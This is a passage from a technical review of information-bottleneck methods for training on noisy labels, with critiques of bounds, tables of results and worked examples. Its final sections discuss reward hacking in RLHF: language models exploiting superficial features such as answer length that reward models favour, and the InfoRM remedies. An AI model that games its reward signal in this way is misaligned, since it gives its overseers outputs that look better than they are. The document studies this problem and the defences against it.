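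Their results with real labels suggest why the penalty might help. A network must store random labels one by one, so the information it needs grows in proportion to the number of images. With real labels, the amount levels off at a value that depends on the dataset but very little on its size. The networks could therefore fit real labels at many values of λ above 1, where they could not memorise random ones. Achille and Soatto also trained on partly corrupted labels, but in those runs they measured stored information, not accuracy on clean labels.

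Harutyunyan, Reing and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Generalization by Controlling Label-Noise Information in Neural Network Weights*, prove that weights with little label information cannot fit noisy labels closely. Let $r$ be the share of the $n$ training labels that the network fails to reproduce, and let $h(r)$ be the entropy of an event with probability $r$. With $K > 2$ classes,

$$r \ge \frac{H(\tilde{y}|x) - I(w;\tilde{\mathbf{y}}|\mathbf{x})/n - h(r)}{\log_2(K-1)}$$

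Suppose 80% of MNIST labels are wrong, with the errors spread evenly over the other nine digits. A network whose weights contain no label information must disagree with at least 80% of the training labels, the same rate as a perfect digit classifier. If the weights store 1 bit of label information per image, this lower bound drops to 40.5%. A low value of $I(w;\tilde{\mathbf{y}}|\mathbf{x})$ rules out memorisation but does not ensure that the network has learned anything, since the weights of a network that ignores its input also contain no label information.

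### Why a compressed representation is not enough

In 2019, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues conjectured that if $I(Z;X)$ is small, so is the generalisation gap, the difference between a network's average loss on new examples and on its training examples. In 2020, Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues found a counterexample in which the encoder learns from the same training set.

Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?*, prove a bound that covers this case. If the encoder does not depend on the training set, then with high probability the gap is at most of the order of

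$$\sqrt{\frac{I(X;Z|\tilde{Y}) + 1}{n}}$$

ignoring logarithmic factors. If the encoder $\phi$ learns from the same $n$ examples, the bound becomes

$$\sqrt{\frac{I(X;Z|\tilde{Y}) + I(\phi;\mathcal{D}) + 1}{n}}$$

The new term is the information that the encoder contains about its training set. Suppose an encoder outputs the observed label for each training photograph and the correct species for every new one. Its output matches every training label but differs from 20% of new observed labels, so the gap is 20 percentage points however large the training set is. The representation never contains more than 1 bit, so the bound for a fixed encoder would shrink towards zero as $n$ grows, even though the gap does not. The bound for a trained encoder does not shrink towards zero, because this encoder has stored at least 0.72 bits per photograph.

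Compression is more useful when the encoder comes from elsewhere, such as a frozen network trained on another dataset. The bound for a fixed encoder then applies, even though the final layers still learn from the noisy labels. In both cases, the gap is measured on observed labels, so a small gap does not by itself guarantee accuracy on clean ones.

Such bounds are better at explaining why stored information matters than at predicting test error. In *On Information Captured by Neural Networks*, Harutyunyan (2023) describes an earlier bound, based on the information the weights share with the training set, as vacuous in realistic settings.

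### Training on predicted gradients

Labels affect the weights only through the gradients used in training. By the data-processing inequality, the weights cannot contain more label information than all the gradients together, so Harutyunyan and colleagues try to limit the label information in the gradients. They first added a penalty on this information to the training loss, but the only property of the classifier that affected the penalty was the size of its last hidden layer's output. The penalty had little effect, raising accuracy on MNIST with 80% wrong labels from 87.2% to 89.3%.

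Their main method, LIMIT, replaces the gradients. With the cross-entropy loss, the gradient with respect to the class scores is $p - e$, where $p$ is the classifier's vector of class probabilities and $e$ has a 1 for the observed label and 0 elsewhere. A training step goes as follows:

1. The classifier computes $p$ from the image.
2. A second network computes its own class probabilities, $q$, from the same image without seeing the label.
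3. The classifier updates its weights using $p - q$ instead of $p - e$.
4. The second network compares its predicted gradient with the true one and updates its own weights to reduce the difference.

The difference in step 4 is $q - e$, so the second network in effect learns to predict the observed label, and the classifier learns from those predictions. Harutyunyan sees the method as a partial justification for co-teaching, in which two networks choose training examples for each other.

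If the second network's weights did not depend on the labels, the classifier's gradients would contain no label information at all. But step 4 trains those weights on the labels, so a second network that memorises errors can pass them on. Harutyunyan and colleagues recognise this risk and penalise the size of $p - q$. They also prove a limit for a version that adds Gaussian noise with variance $\sigma^2$ to the predicted gradient. If the average squared length of $p - q$ is at most $L^2$, the label information in one step is at most

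$$\frac{K}{2}\log_2\!\left(1 + \frac{L^2}{K\sigma^2}\right)$$

This guarantee is too weak to justify LIMIT, so the case for the method comes from experiments. With ten classes, $L^2 = 0.1$ and $\sigma = 0.1$, the guarantee allows 5 bits in a single step, while the total uncertainty about an MNIST label with 80% noise is only 3.26 bits. Harutyunyan and colleagues prefer a version without the added noise, because it trains faster and works well, but for that version the bound is infinite.

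On MNIST with 80% wrong labels, networks with dropout or weight decay soon reproduced more than 20% of the training labels, so they were memorising wrong labels. LIMIT stayed near 20%. It needed the size penalty to do this, and a larger penalty reduced overfitting.

The table compares the percentage test accuracy of ordinary cross-entropy, LIMIT and L_DMI. L_DMI is Xu and colleagues' loss, designed so that class-conditional noise does not change which classifier is best when data are unlimited. The LIMIT figures are for a second network that minimises absolute error. Except on MNIST, that network started from a classifier trained on the noisy labels. Pair noise relabels examples from four of the ten classes as a similar class, for example cats as dogs.

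| Training labels | Cross-entropy | L_DMI | LIMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 50% uniform noise | 97.2 | 98.3 | 99.0 |
| MNIST, 80% uniform noise | 87.2 | 88.8 | 97.7 |
| CIFAR-10, 40% uniform noise | 81.0 | 85.0 | 90.2 |
| CIFAR-10, 80% uniform noise | 38.8 | 38.9 | 44.3 |
| CIFAR-10, 40% pair noise | 81.8 | 89.6 | 90.0 |
| CIFAR-100, 40% uniform noise | 44.9 | 46.1 | 60.8 |
| Clothing1M, about 40% wrong | 68.9 | 71.2 | 70.5 |

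Most of LIMIT's gains under uniform label noise are large, and adding noise to the gradients does not explain them. On MNIST with 80% wrong labels, adding Gaussian noise to the ordinary gradients gave 85.3% accuracy, slightly worse than training without it. LIMIT still needs enough data. With only 1,000 images at the same label noise level, its best version reached 37.1%, compared with 27.0% for cross-entropy.

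On Clothing1M, a collection of a million clothing photographs with real labelling errors, LIMIT had no clear advantage over L_DMI. A version of LIMIT that minimises squared error reached 71.4% accuracy, but its difference from L_DMI was well within the margin of error. The labelling errors in Clothing1M depend on the image, so the second network can learn some of them as general rules, which the measure $I(w;\tilde{\mathbf{y}}|\mathbf{x})$ does not count as memorisation.

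LIMIT can also help find wrong labels, because the predicted and true gradients tend to differ more when the label is wrong. The difference was larger for a randomly chosen wrong label than for a randomly chosen correct one 91% of the time on CIFAR-10 with 40% pair noise, and more than 99% of the time in three tests with uniform noise.

### Separate encoders for clean and noisy information

LIMIT does not compress the representation. LaT-IB, the method that Huang and colleagues propose in *Is the Information Bottleneck Robust Enough?*, keeps the bottleneck and adds a second encoder. Encoder $S$ is meant to capture clean label information and encoder $T$ the errors, and they share one decoder. The objective, which training minimises, is

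$$-I(\tilde{Y};S,T) + \beta\, I(X;S,T) + \gamma\, I(S;T|\tilde{Y})$$

The prediction and compression terms are the same as in the ordinary objective, but applied to the pair. The last term is zero when $S$ and $T$ are independent given the observed label.

Swapping $S$ and $T$ leaves this objective unchanged, so nothing in it makes $S$ the clean encoder, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge. The objective also does not rule out memorisation. If $S$ copies the observed label of every training photograph and $T$ is constant, the last term is zero and the other two equal those of the memorising code that minimises the ordinary objective.

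Huang and colleagues support the objective with two lemmas. One of them, the nuisance invariance lemma, applies Achille and Soatto's nuisance bound to the pair and the observed labels. It therefore covers fog unrelated to those labels, but not fog that caused annotators to make mistakes.

The feature convergence lemma is meant to link $S$ to the clean label $Y$ and $T$ to a variable $Y_n$ that represents the noisy label information:

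$$-I(Y;S) - I(Y_n;T) - \varepsilon \le -I(\tilde{Y};S,T) + I(S;T|\tilde{Y})$$

If this holds, lowering the right-hand side enough forces $S$ to contain more clean information or $T$ to contain more noisy information. But the lemma assumes that $I(Y_n;S)$ and $I(Y;T)$ are already small, at most half the larger of $I(S;T)$ and $\varepsilon$, which is much of the separation the method is meant to achieve. It also assumes that the observed label contains all the information about both $Y$ and $Y_n$, but in practice one cannot tell from the label "cat" whether the annotator was right.

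The inequality can fail even when these assumptions hold. Suppose $Y$ and $Y_n$ are independent coin tosses, $\tilde{Y}$ records both, $S$ records whether they match, and $T$ is constant. $S$ has no information about either toss alone but 1 bit about the pair. The left-hand side is then $-\varepsilon$ and the right-hand side is −1, so the inequality is false for any $\varepsilon$ below 1 bit. The proof omits information that appears only when the two variables are combined. The lemmas may motivate the method, but they do not guarantee that it separates clean labels from errors.

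### How training chooses the clean encoder

In practice, the training procedure gives $S$ its role. It relies on earlier findings that networks tend to fit correctly labelled examples before wrongly labelled ones. Training has three phases:

1. *Warm-up.* Encoder $S$ and the decoder train on all the observed labels with ordinary cross-entropy, without a compression penalty.
2. *Knowledge injection.* A selection rule sorts the examples into clean, noisy and uncertain sets. $S$ then trains on the clean set and $T$ on the noisy set. Both train on the uncertain set, using their own predictions as labels. The compression penalty also begins here.
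3. *Robust training.* Both encoders train on the full objective. The basic idea is that each example trains whichever encoder predicts its observed label better, although the version for images relaxes this. A discriminator pushes $S$ and $T$ towards independence, much as in AdverISF.

Within each observed class, the rule selects examples by how well $S$ predicts the observed label and by the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the outputs of $S$ and $T$, which tends to be larger when their predictions disagree. Examples with a good prediction and a small divergence enter the clean set, and those with a poor prediction and a large divergence enter the noisy set. The rule also uses the network's confidence. When Huang and colleagues removed the divergence score, the two encoders' accuracies moved further apart but the final accuracy fell. They think $T$ had failed to learn anything useful from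 the noisy examples.

LaT-IB also uses several techniques that do not depend on a bottleneck. During robust training, it gradually blends its own predictions into the image labels. In graphs, it replaces the labels of nodes that it classifies confidently. For images, it combines parts of different pictures and uses a loss from ProMix, a competing method. A gain over VIB could come from any of these changes.

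The compression term probably did not cause the gain, because LaT-IB became more accurate as β decreased. LaT-IB did tolerate larger values of β than VIB, which collapsed at β = 0.01 with 50% symmetric noise. This is consistent with VIB's collapse being an optimisation failure, since the warm-up gives LaT-IB a useful representation before compression begins. However, the two methods differ in too many ways for this comparison to establish why VIB collapsed.

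### Results with noisy labels

Huang and colleagues compared LaT-IB with VIB and with two-stage methods, which correct the labels first and then train VIB on them. ELR+ corrects labels using a regularisation penalty, while ProMix mixes images and selects confident examples. CIFAR-100N and Animal-10N, like CIFAR-10N, contain real human labelling errors. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

| Training labels | VIB | ELR+, then VIB | ProMix, then VIB | LaT-IB |
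|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal-10N, about 8% wrong | 76.28 | 85.87 | 85.47 | 88.49 |
| CIFAR-10N "aggregate", 9% wrong | 86.11 | 92.65 | 92.35 | 94.17 |
| CIFAR-10, 20% symmetric noise | 81.49 | 93.16 | 92.98 | 94.56 |
| CIFAR-10N "worst", 40% wrong | 73.80 | 86.68 | 91.24 | 87.95 |
| CIFAR-100N, 40% wrong | 53.29 | 61.06 | 63.91 | 63.59 |
| CIFAR-10, 40% asymmetric noise | 79.27 | 84.75 | 91.87 | 88.89 |
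| CIFAR-10, 50% symmetric noise | 72.58 | 91.28 | 92.40 | 91.13 |

LaT-IB beat VIB by a wide margin in every row. Of the paper's 12 image settings, LaT-IB was the most accurate in the seven with noise rates of 20% or less, and the combination of ProMix followed by VIB was the most accurate in the five with rates of 40% or more. The difference between these two on CIFAR-100N is too small to mean much, but the others are between 1.3 and 3.3 percentage points.

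Huang and colleagues also tried a much simpler change, replacing VIB's cross-entropy loss with generalised cross-entropy, a compromise between cross-entropy and absolute error. With 50% symmetric noise on CIFAR-10, this raised VIB's accuracy from 72.6% to 84.8%, closing about two thirds of the gap to LaT-IB. But it lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100N from 53.3% to 50.7%.

In node classification on Pubmed, LaT-IB was more accurate than GIB with clean labels and at all eight noise settings. With 40% uniform noise, it scored 72.2%, compared with 62.7% for GIB alone and 53.3% for GIB preceded by the better of two denoisers. With 40% pair noise, LaT-IB scored 68.8% and GIB scored 55.6%, but GIB's result varied by about 14 points between three runs, so the size of this gain is uncertain. On two other graphs, however, LaT-IB scored lower than GIB with 20% uniform noise, by about one point on Cora and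 two points on DBLP.

### Denoising before compression

Huang and colleagues argue that correcting the labels first is suboptimal, and offer a theorem in support. Let $f_1$ be a denoiser that produces corrected labels $Y'$, let $f_2$ be a bottleneck network trained on them, and let $g$ be a one-stage network that removes noise as well as $f_1$ does. With $K$ classes, the theorem gives

$$P\big(f_2(X) \ne g(X)\big) \ge \frac{H(Y'|X) - 1}{\log_2(K-1)}$$

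This bounds how often the two networks disagree, not how often $f_2$ is wrong. The proof treats $f_1$ and $g$ as identical, so a disagreement means $f_2$ has departed from the corrected label. That is an improvement if the corrected label was wrong and $f_2$ gives the right one.

The bound is also often vacuous. If the denoiser corrects each label from the image alone, then $H(Y'|X) = 0$ and the right-hand side is negative. With ten classes and random errors spread evenly among them, the right-hand side is positive only if more than about 13.5% of the corrected labels are still wrong. The theorem is therefore too weak to rule out ProMix's lead of 91.24% to 87.95% on CIFAR-10N "worst". ProMix may also be better at removing noise, whereas the theorem assumes equal ability.

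The appendix has more direct evidence that a second stage can do harm. Training VIB on labels corrected by ELR+ often gave lower accuracy than ELR+ alone. This is a reason to leave out VIB rather than denoising, and it suggests that the table understates what denoisers can do without a bottleneck. The paper's accuracy tables do not list ELR+ or ProMix on their own, so they do not show whether LaT-IB beats either. Huang and colleagues also shortened ProMix's training to keep it under 24 hours, though they report only a minor loss of accuracy.

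The best version of LIMIT, another method without a bottleneck, scored 90.3% on CIFAR-10 with 40% of labels wrong, while LaT-IB scored 91.1% with about 45% wrong. The two studies used different data augmentation and training settings, so this shows only that the methods are in the same range. LaT-IB's clearer advantage over ProMix is its shorter training time on CIFAR-10N, 5.2 hours compared with 14.5 hours for ProMix followed by VIB.

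### The claim of adversarial robustness

Huang and colleagues also attacked networks that had trained on noisy labels. These are the accuracies on CIFAR-10N "worst", in per cent.

| Change per pixel | VIB | ProMix, then VIB | LaT-IB |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.8 | 91.2 | 88.0 |
| 0.05 | 43.3 | 52.9 | 64.4 |
| 0.1 | 36.6 | 36.1 | 54.2 |
| 0.2 | 32.2 | 23.8 | 43.9 |

They conclude that LaT-IB is strongly robust and that two-stage methods have more vulnerable parts. But they tested only the single-step FGS attack, which cannot rule out gradient obfuscation. Korshunova and Stutz used stronger attacks to reduce their best CEB network to 15.8% accuracy, with a limit on pixel changes less than a third of the 0.1 used here, if pixel values run from 0 to 1. A score of 54.2% without adversarial training therefore more likely reflects a weak attack than real robustness.

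The comparison with the two-stage methods is also uneven. Huang and colleagues attacked the denoiser as well and trained VIB on its output under attack, so the two-stage methods faced an attack during training that LaT-IB did not. A fairer test would leave the training data unchanged and use stronger attacks on the trained networks.

### When errors look like a rule

The selection rule works best when wrong labels are hard to predict. If annotators label every dark photograph of a dog "cat", a network can fit these labels early because darkness is easy to learn, and the rule may then put them in the clean set. The photographs and observed labels would be the same if the dark animals really were cats, so any method needs some correct labels or an assumption about how the errors arise to tell the two situations apart.

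The image results are consistent with this. LaT-IB was less accurate with the human errors in CIFAR-10N "worst", which depend partly on the image, than with 50% symmetric noise, even though the symmetric noise made slightly more labels wrong. LaT-IB does not fully separate clean labels from wrong ones even when the errors are random. On Cora with 40% uniform noise, $S$ reproduced about 65% of the training labels, mostly correct ones, but $T$ gradually fitted all the labels, both clean and wrong, contrary to the assumption of the feature convergence lemma.

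Limiting label information in the weights does not solve the problem either. In the dark-dog example, the photograph determines the observed label, so $H(\tilde{\mathbf{y}}|\mathbf{x}) = 0$ and $I(w;\tilde{\mathbf{y}}|\mathbf{x})$ is zero for every network, including one that labels every dark dog a cat. LIMIT's second network could learn the same mistake from the photographs and pass it on to the classifier.

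## Why noise shared by inputs and targets defeats the objective

The dark photographs of dogs labelled "cat" have shared noise, because the darkness is visible in the input and determines the error in the label. Class-conditional errors enter a representation only when a network memorises a finite training set. With shared noise, the wrong answer can score better than the right one on the exact objective, even with unlimited data and perfect optimisation.

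### The nuisance bound without independence

Achille and Soatto's nuisance bound assumes that the nuisance is independent of the target. Without that assumption, and with the observed label $\tilde{Y}$ as the target, the derivation changes as follows:

1. As before, the data-processing inequality and the chain rule give $I(Z;N) + I(Z;\tilde{Y}|N) \le I(Z;X)$.
2. By the chain rule, $I(Z;\tilde{Y}|N) = I(Z,N;\tilde{Y}) - I(N;\tilde{Y})$. The pair $(Z,N)$ contains at least as much information about the label as $Z$ alone, so $I(Z;\tilde{Y}|N) \ge I(Z;\tilde{Y}) - I(N;\tilde{Y})$.
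3. Substituting this into step 1 gives

$$I(Z;N) \le I(Z;X) - I(Z;\tilde{Y}) + I(N;\tilde{Y})$$

The new term, $I(N;\tilde{Y})$, is the information the nuisance gives about the observed label. It depends only on the data, so compression cannot lower it. The objective also rewards keeping this information, because it helps predict the observed label.

When the input determines the observed label, the bound holds with equality for a minimal sufficient representation. The first two terms on the right cancel, leaving $I(Z;N) \le I(N;\tilde{Y})$. The representation also determines the label, so it contains at least as much information about the nuisance as the label does, which gives $I(Z;N) \ge I(N;\tilde{Y})$.

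### Dark photographs

Suppose half the photographs in a dataset show dogs and half show cats, and a fifth of each are dark. Annotators label every dark photograph "cat" and every bright one correctly, so a tenth of all labels are wrong. The species is still recognisable in the dark photographs. For simplicity, the input contains only the species and whether the photograph is dark.

The species and the darkness of the photograph together determine the observed label, so the minimal sufficient representation is the observed label. It separates dogs in bright photographs from everything else. It contains 0.171 bits about darkness, which equals $I(N;\tilde{Y})$, and it matches the true species in 90% of photographs.

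Changing β does not help. A code for the species contains 0.610 bits about the observed label and has a compression term of 1 bit. For a code for the observed label, both quantities are 0.971 bits. The observed-label code is better on both terms, so it has the lower objective at every β, and the species code is never optimal. For β between 0 and 1, Kolchinsky and colleagues' result for deterministic labels shows that the observed label is optimal. From β = 1 upwards, even a constant does better than the species code.

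Now suppose the camera corrects the brightness before the network receives the photograph. A fifth of the dogs still have the label "cat", but nothing in the input shows which ones. The noise is now class-conditional and invertible, so the minimal sufficient representation is the species, and a small β recovers it almost exactly. Removing the brightness information also makes the network more accurate, because the most likely observed label is now correct for every photograph, with 80% of dogs labelled "dog".

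### Labels that a visible mark reverses

In the dark photographs, the nuisance makes one label more common, but a nuisance can also cause label errors without changing how common either label is. Suppose a fifth of the photographs come from a camera that prints a date stamp, and a clerk swapped the labels "dog" and "cat" on all of them. Each label is as common among the stamped photographs as among the rest, so the stamp is independent of the observed label and $I(N;\tilde{Y}) = 0$.

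The original nuisance bound therefore applies, so a minimal sufficient representation contains no information about the stamp. But that representation is again the observed label, which now matches the species only 80% of the time. The table compares the codes in both examples, with information in bits.

| Example | Code | $I(Z;X)$ | $I(Z;\tilde{Y})$ | $I(Z;N)$ | Matches species |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
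| Dark photographs | Observed label | 0.971 | 0.971 | 0.171 | 90% |
| Dark photographs | Species | 1 | 0.610 | 0 | 100% |
| Date stamps | Observed label | 1 | 1 | 0 | 80% |
| Date stamps | Species | 1 | 0.278 | 0 | 100% |

With date stamps, both codes have a compression term of 1 bit, so the code for the observed label is better by 0.722 bits whatever the value of β. Cropping the stamps out of the photographs makes the noise class-conditional with a 20% flip rate, and a network trained with the objective can then learn the species when β is below 0.36.

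Invariance to the nuisance is therefore not enough. A better measure of the damage is $I(Z;\tilde{Y}|Y)$, the information the representation contains about the observed label beyond what the clean label gives. Suppose the input determines the clean label. Once a sufficient representation is known, neither the input nor the clean label can add anything about the observed label, and it follows that

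$$I(Z;\tilde{Y}|Y) = I(X;\tilde{Y}|Y)$$

Every sufficient representation therefore contains all the information the input has about the errors. This is 0.361 bits for the dark photographs, 0.722 bits for the date stamps, and zero for class-conditional noise.

### When most labels are still correct

In both examples, some recognisable kind of photograph is always mislabelled. Shared noise does less harm when only a minority of that kind is mislabelled. Suppose annotators label 40% of dark dogs "cat" and label everything else correctly. A minimal sufficient representation then has three values, for bright dogs, dark dogs and cats. It still contains information about darkness, but the most likely label for a dark dog is "dog", so a classifier that chooses the most likely label makes no mistakes.

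The result also depends on β. The three-valued code contains 0.104 bits more about the observed label than the species code does, but its compression term is 0.361 bits larger, so the species code is better under the objective when β is above 0.29. Compression can therefore remove shared noise that predicts the labels only weakly. But it would also remove a genuine distinction that predicted the labels equally weakly, because the objective treats both the same way.

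### How link prediction creates two-sided noise

Link prediction takes its inputs and targets from the same observed edges, so false edges can appear in both. The test edges usually come from the same graph too. Zhou and colleagues used the common split of 85% of a graph's edges for training, 5% for validation and 10% for testing.

Whether this noise is shared depends on where the false edges came from. If they are scattered at random, a false edge in the input gives no information about which targets are false. But suppose a mix-up of surnames credits a biology paper with 40 citations that belong to a physicist. If half of these false links are in the input and half are in the targets, the network receives 20 links from physics papers and learns to predict the other 20. The false links in the input then play the same role as the darkness in the photographs. If the test edges come from the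 same database, some contain the same error, and reproducing it raises the test score.

Zhou and colleagues split clean training data and then added random false edges separately to the inputs and the targets, so their experiments do not include such a common cause. In an appendix, they suggest that false edges in real data "might come from similar sources", such as annotators' biases. They also call the two kinds of noise coupled, because the false edges in the inputs and targets join papers with a similar range of feature similarity. But two independent random samples from the same graph would also have similar ranges.

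Their false targets are therefore close to class-conditional noise, since the input cannot be used to tell which unlinked pairs have been marked as linked. The study measures the harm from noise in both inputs and targets, which is weaker evidence about shared noise than a test where the input and target errors are related.

### Scores with two-sided edge noise

Zhou and colleagues trained three kinds of graph network, with two, four or six layers, on six graphs. They report the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen true edge scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

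The table gives results for a four-layer GCN with 60% noise, averaged over five runs. Zhou and colleagues list VIB-GSL as "VIB", but it is a later method than Alemi and colleagues' original VIB and uses a variational bottleneck to learn a cleaner graph structure.

| Graph | Noise | Standard training | GIB | VIB-GSL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | None | 0.869 | 0.858 | not reported |
| Cora | Inputs only | 0.749 | 0.774 | 0.801 |
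| Cora | Targets only | 0.806 | 0.816 | 0.804 |
| Cora | Both | 0.697 | 0.715 | 0.722 |
| Citeseer | None | 0.832 | 0.833 | not reported |
| Citeseer | Inputs only | 0.758 | 0.780 | 0.770 |
| Citeseer | Targets only | 0.766 | 0.765 | 0.774 |
| Citeseer | Both | 0.709 | 0.712 | 0.719 |
| Pubmed | None | 0.918 | 0.902 | not reported |
| Pubmed | Inputs only | 0.865 | 0.862 | 0.852 |
| Pubmed | Targets only | 0.907 | 0.906 | 0.898 |
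| Pubmed | Both | 0.864 | 0.854 | 0.850 |

On Cora, two-sided noise lowered the AUC of standard training by 0.172, and GIB recovered only about a tenth of that. This gain is uncertain because the standard deviation between runs was about 0.04 for both methods.

Zhou and colleagues emphasise that two-sided noise does much more damage than noise on one side. This is true on Cora and Citeseer at this noise level, but the two sources of noise do not seem to make each other worse. On Cora, noise in the inputs alone lowered the score by 0.120, noise in the targets alone lowered it by 0.063, and both together lowered it by slightly less than the sum of the two. The same is true on Citeseer and Pubmed, but not on a graph of Facebook users, where two-sided noise lowered the score by 0.043 and the separate losses add up to 0.023. One would expect unrelated errors to produce roughly additive losses.

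The results also do not show that noisy targets cause GIB's failure. Over all six graphs and three noise levels, GIB beat standard training in 10 of 18 cases with two-sided noise and in 11 of 18 with noise only in the inputs, the kind it was designed for. GIB barely helped in either setting, so there was little benefit for noisy targets to remove.

The VIB-GSL results fit the theory better. On Cora, its average gain over standard training was 0.061 with noisy inputs and 0.025 with noise in both inputs and targets. On Citeseer, the gains were 0.042 and 0.023, although the individual results were erratic.

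Network depth mattered more than GIB. On Cora with 60% two-sided noise, a two-layer GCN with standard training scored 0.796, compared with 0.715 for the four-layer network with GIB. Adding GIB to the two-layer network raised its score only to 0.804. A shallower network uses fewer nodes for each representation, which may limit how far the effects of a false edge spread, but the two-layer network was also better on clean data.

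### Representation collapse

To find out how noise affects the network's representations, Zhou and colleagues made two randomly altered copies of each graph and measured the average distance between the two representations of the same edge. A small distance means the representation is stable. As two-sided noise rose from zero to 60%, this distance grew from 0.616 to 0.732 on Cora and from 0.445 to 0.696 on Citeseer. GIB reduced the distances at 60% noise to 0.692 and 0.623, but they were still larger than without noise.

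Zhou and colleagues also plotted the direction of each edge's representation on a circle. The directions were spread fairly evenly with clean data but gathered in a few regions as noise increased, which makes edges harder to tell apart. The paper calls this bunching representation collapse.

Neither measurement is enough by itself. A supervised contrastive method, which pulls together edges with the same label, had a distance of only 0.024 on Cora with 60% noise, which suggests very stable representations. The plots show that these representations had collapsed almost to single points, and collapsed representations can be stable without being useful.

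When only the targets were noisy, the training loss on false edges gradually fell towards the loss on true ones. The network was memorising the false edges, as image classifiers do with random label errors. This memorisation, and the fact that the false edges were placed independently, suggest that finite data caused much of the damage from noisy targets. One could test for shared noise by attaching the same number of false edges to a few nodes, so that they appear around those nodes in both the inputs and the targets, and comparing the result with random placement.

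### Human errors in image labels

Annotators' mistakes are a more direct example of shared noise, since a confusing image can cause the error in its own label. *Is the Information Bottleneck Robust Enough?* argues that information about the observed labels includes information about the wrong ones. That argument fails for class-conditional noise but holds here, because the image itself helps predict the mistake.

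To measure how much it matters that human labelling errors depend on the individual image, one could compare them with random errors that confuse each pair of classes as often as people do. Any remaining difference would come from that dependence. Evenly spread random errors would not be a fair comparison, because human errors also concentrate on similar classes, such as cats and dogs.

### Reward models and long answers

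Reward models for language models are a well-documented case where the feature to be removed is related to the labels. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people choose the better of two responses. A reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model then learns to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. If the reward model relies on a superficial feature, the language model can exploit that feature, which researchers call reward hacking.

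Answer length is a common example. People often prefer detailed answers, which tend to be long, so the reward model may learn to reward length itself. *InfoRM* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposes an information bottleneck as a remedy. It describes the features to be removed as correlated with the preference labels but irrelevant to what people actually want. By that description, $I(N;\tilde{Y}) > 0$, so the original nuisance bound does not apply, and the prediction term rewards keeping these features.

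InfoRM turns each response into a random code of up to 128 numbers, from which a small network $g$ computes the reward. For a chosen response $x_w$ and a rejected response $x_l$, the training loss is

$$-\log \sigma\big(g(z_w) - g(z_l)\big) + \beta\Big(D_{KL}[p(z|x_w)\,\|\,r(z)] + D_{KL}[p(z|x_l)\,\|\,r(z)]\Big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $r(z)$ is a standard Gaussian. This is VIB applied to comparisons. The paper's exact objective penalises only $I(X;Z|\tilde{Y})$, as the conditional entropy bottleneck does, but the computable loss replaces it with the looser bound on $I(X;Z)$.

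The first experiments used a larger reward model, based on the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna model, to simulate human judgement. It labelled pairs of responses, and the researchers deliberately mislabelled 25% of them. They trained smaller reward models on these labels and used those to train a language model. With an ordinary reward model, the score it gave the language model kept rising while the simulated human's score fell. With InfoRM, both scores kept rising, with or without the mislabelled pairs.

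This is good evidence that InfoRM can tolerate mislabelled comparisons, but probably not evidence about shared noise. If the researchers chose the mislabelled pairs at random, the label errors were unrelated to anything in the responses.

The next experiments used real human preferences. The researchers trained 7-billion-parameter models and used GPT-4 to compare the responses from InfoRM with those from a standard reward model. They also compared InfoRM with a standard reward model plus a KL penalty, which keeps the language model close to its starting version. The table gives InfoRM's wins and losses in per cent, and the rest were ties.

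| Test prompts | Against standard: wins | Losses | Against standard with KL penalty: wins | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, helpfulness | 54.5 | 12.0 | 49.0 | 19.5 |
| Anthropic, harmlessness | 54.2 | 13.3 | 44.3 | 11.4 |
| AlpacaFarm instructions | 45.1 | 23.5 | 38.5 | 26.3 |
| Reddit summaries | 70.4 | 11.6 | 68.6 | 9.8 |

InfoRM also led to much shorter responses than the standard reward model on a dozen sets of prompts. Miao and colleagues take this as evidence that the bottleneck filters out length. But a bottleneck that made the reward less sensitive to every feature would also give the language model less incentive to write long responses, so shorter responses do not show how much information about length the representation contains.

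InfoRM and the standard reward model were almost equally accurate on new comparisons from the same human dataset, at 73.7% and 73.6% for helpfulness and 72.7% and 72.3% for harmlessness. If annotators favour length for its own sake, a model that ignored length should predict their choices slightly less well, but InfoRM showed no such loss. It did better than the standard model on different data, with 46.9% against 40.6% on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. These results are evidence that InfoRM generalises better, but not direct evidence that it has removed a bias shared by the annotators.

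Compression could still remove a weak length bias. Suppose the longer response wins 60% of comparisons for reasons unrelated to quality. Length order then contains only 0.029 bits about the label, and its correlation with the label is 0.2. For independent Gaussian features, the exact objective keeps a feature only if β is below its squared correlation with the label, which would be 0.04 here. InfoRM worked best at β = 0.1, which suggests it would discard the length feature. This is only a rough estimate because InfoRM uses bounds instead of the exact objective and applies its penalty to both responses.

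If the longer response won 80% of comparisons instead, the squared correlation would be 0.36 and the same β would keep the bias. That β would also remove a genuine sign of quality if it were as weak as the 60% bias. InfoRM's success therefore need not mean that it separates what people want from what merely predicts their choices.

The later version of the work, *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025), adds a safeguard that does not depend on the preference labels. The researchers found that responses that exploit the reward model tend to lie far from the original language model's responses in InfoRM's representation, so they penalise this distance while the language model trains. Part of their justification is that robust reward models are hard to build, so some errors will remain. The penalty can catch unusual responses, but it is less suited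 to a bias that makes responses only a little longer, within the normal range.

### Naming the nuisance

Another approach is to specify the bias in advance. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) trains a reward model to keep information about the responses in its predictions while reducing the information those predictions share with a chosen attribute, such as length. This is more targeted than compressing the whole input. But if good answers tend to be longer, making predictions independent of length also removes some of the reward for useful detail.

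The dark photographs show another limit. Suppose training adds a penalty on $I(Z;N)$, where $N$ is darkness. The species code contains no information about darkness, so a large enough penalty makes it better than the code for the observed label. However, a third code gives the species for bright photographs and the result of a coin toss for dark ones. It also contains no information about darkness and has the same 0.610 bits about the observed label as the species code, but its compression term is 0.8 bits instead of 1.

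The coin toss therefore scores better on the objective than the true species does. This code is right for every bright photograph and half the dark ones, so it matches the species 90% of the time, the same rate as the observed label. It does no better because every dark photograph is labelled "cat", so those labels contain no information about the species. A real network might still apply what it learned from bright photographs to dark ones, but the information terms do not reward it for doing so. With the date stamps, the penalty has no effect on the code for the observed label, which is already independent of the stamp.

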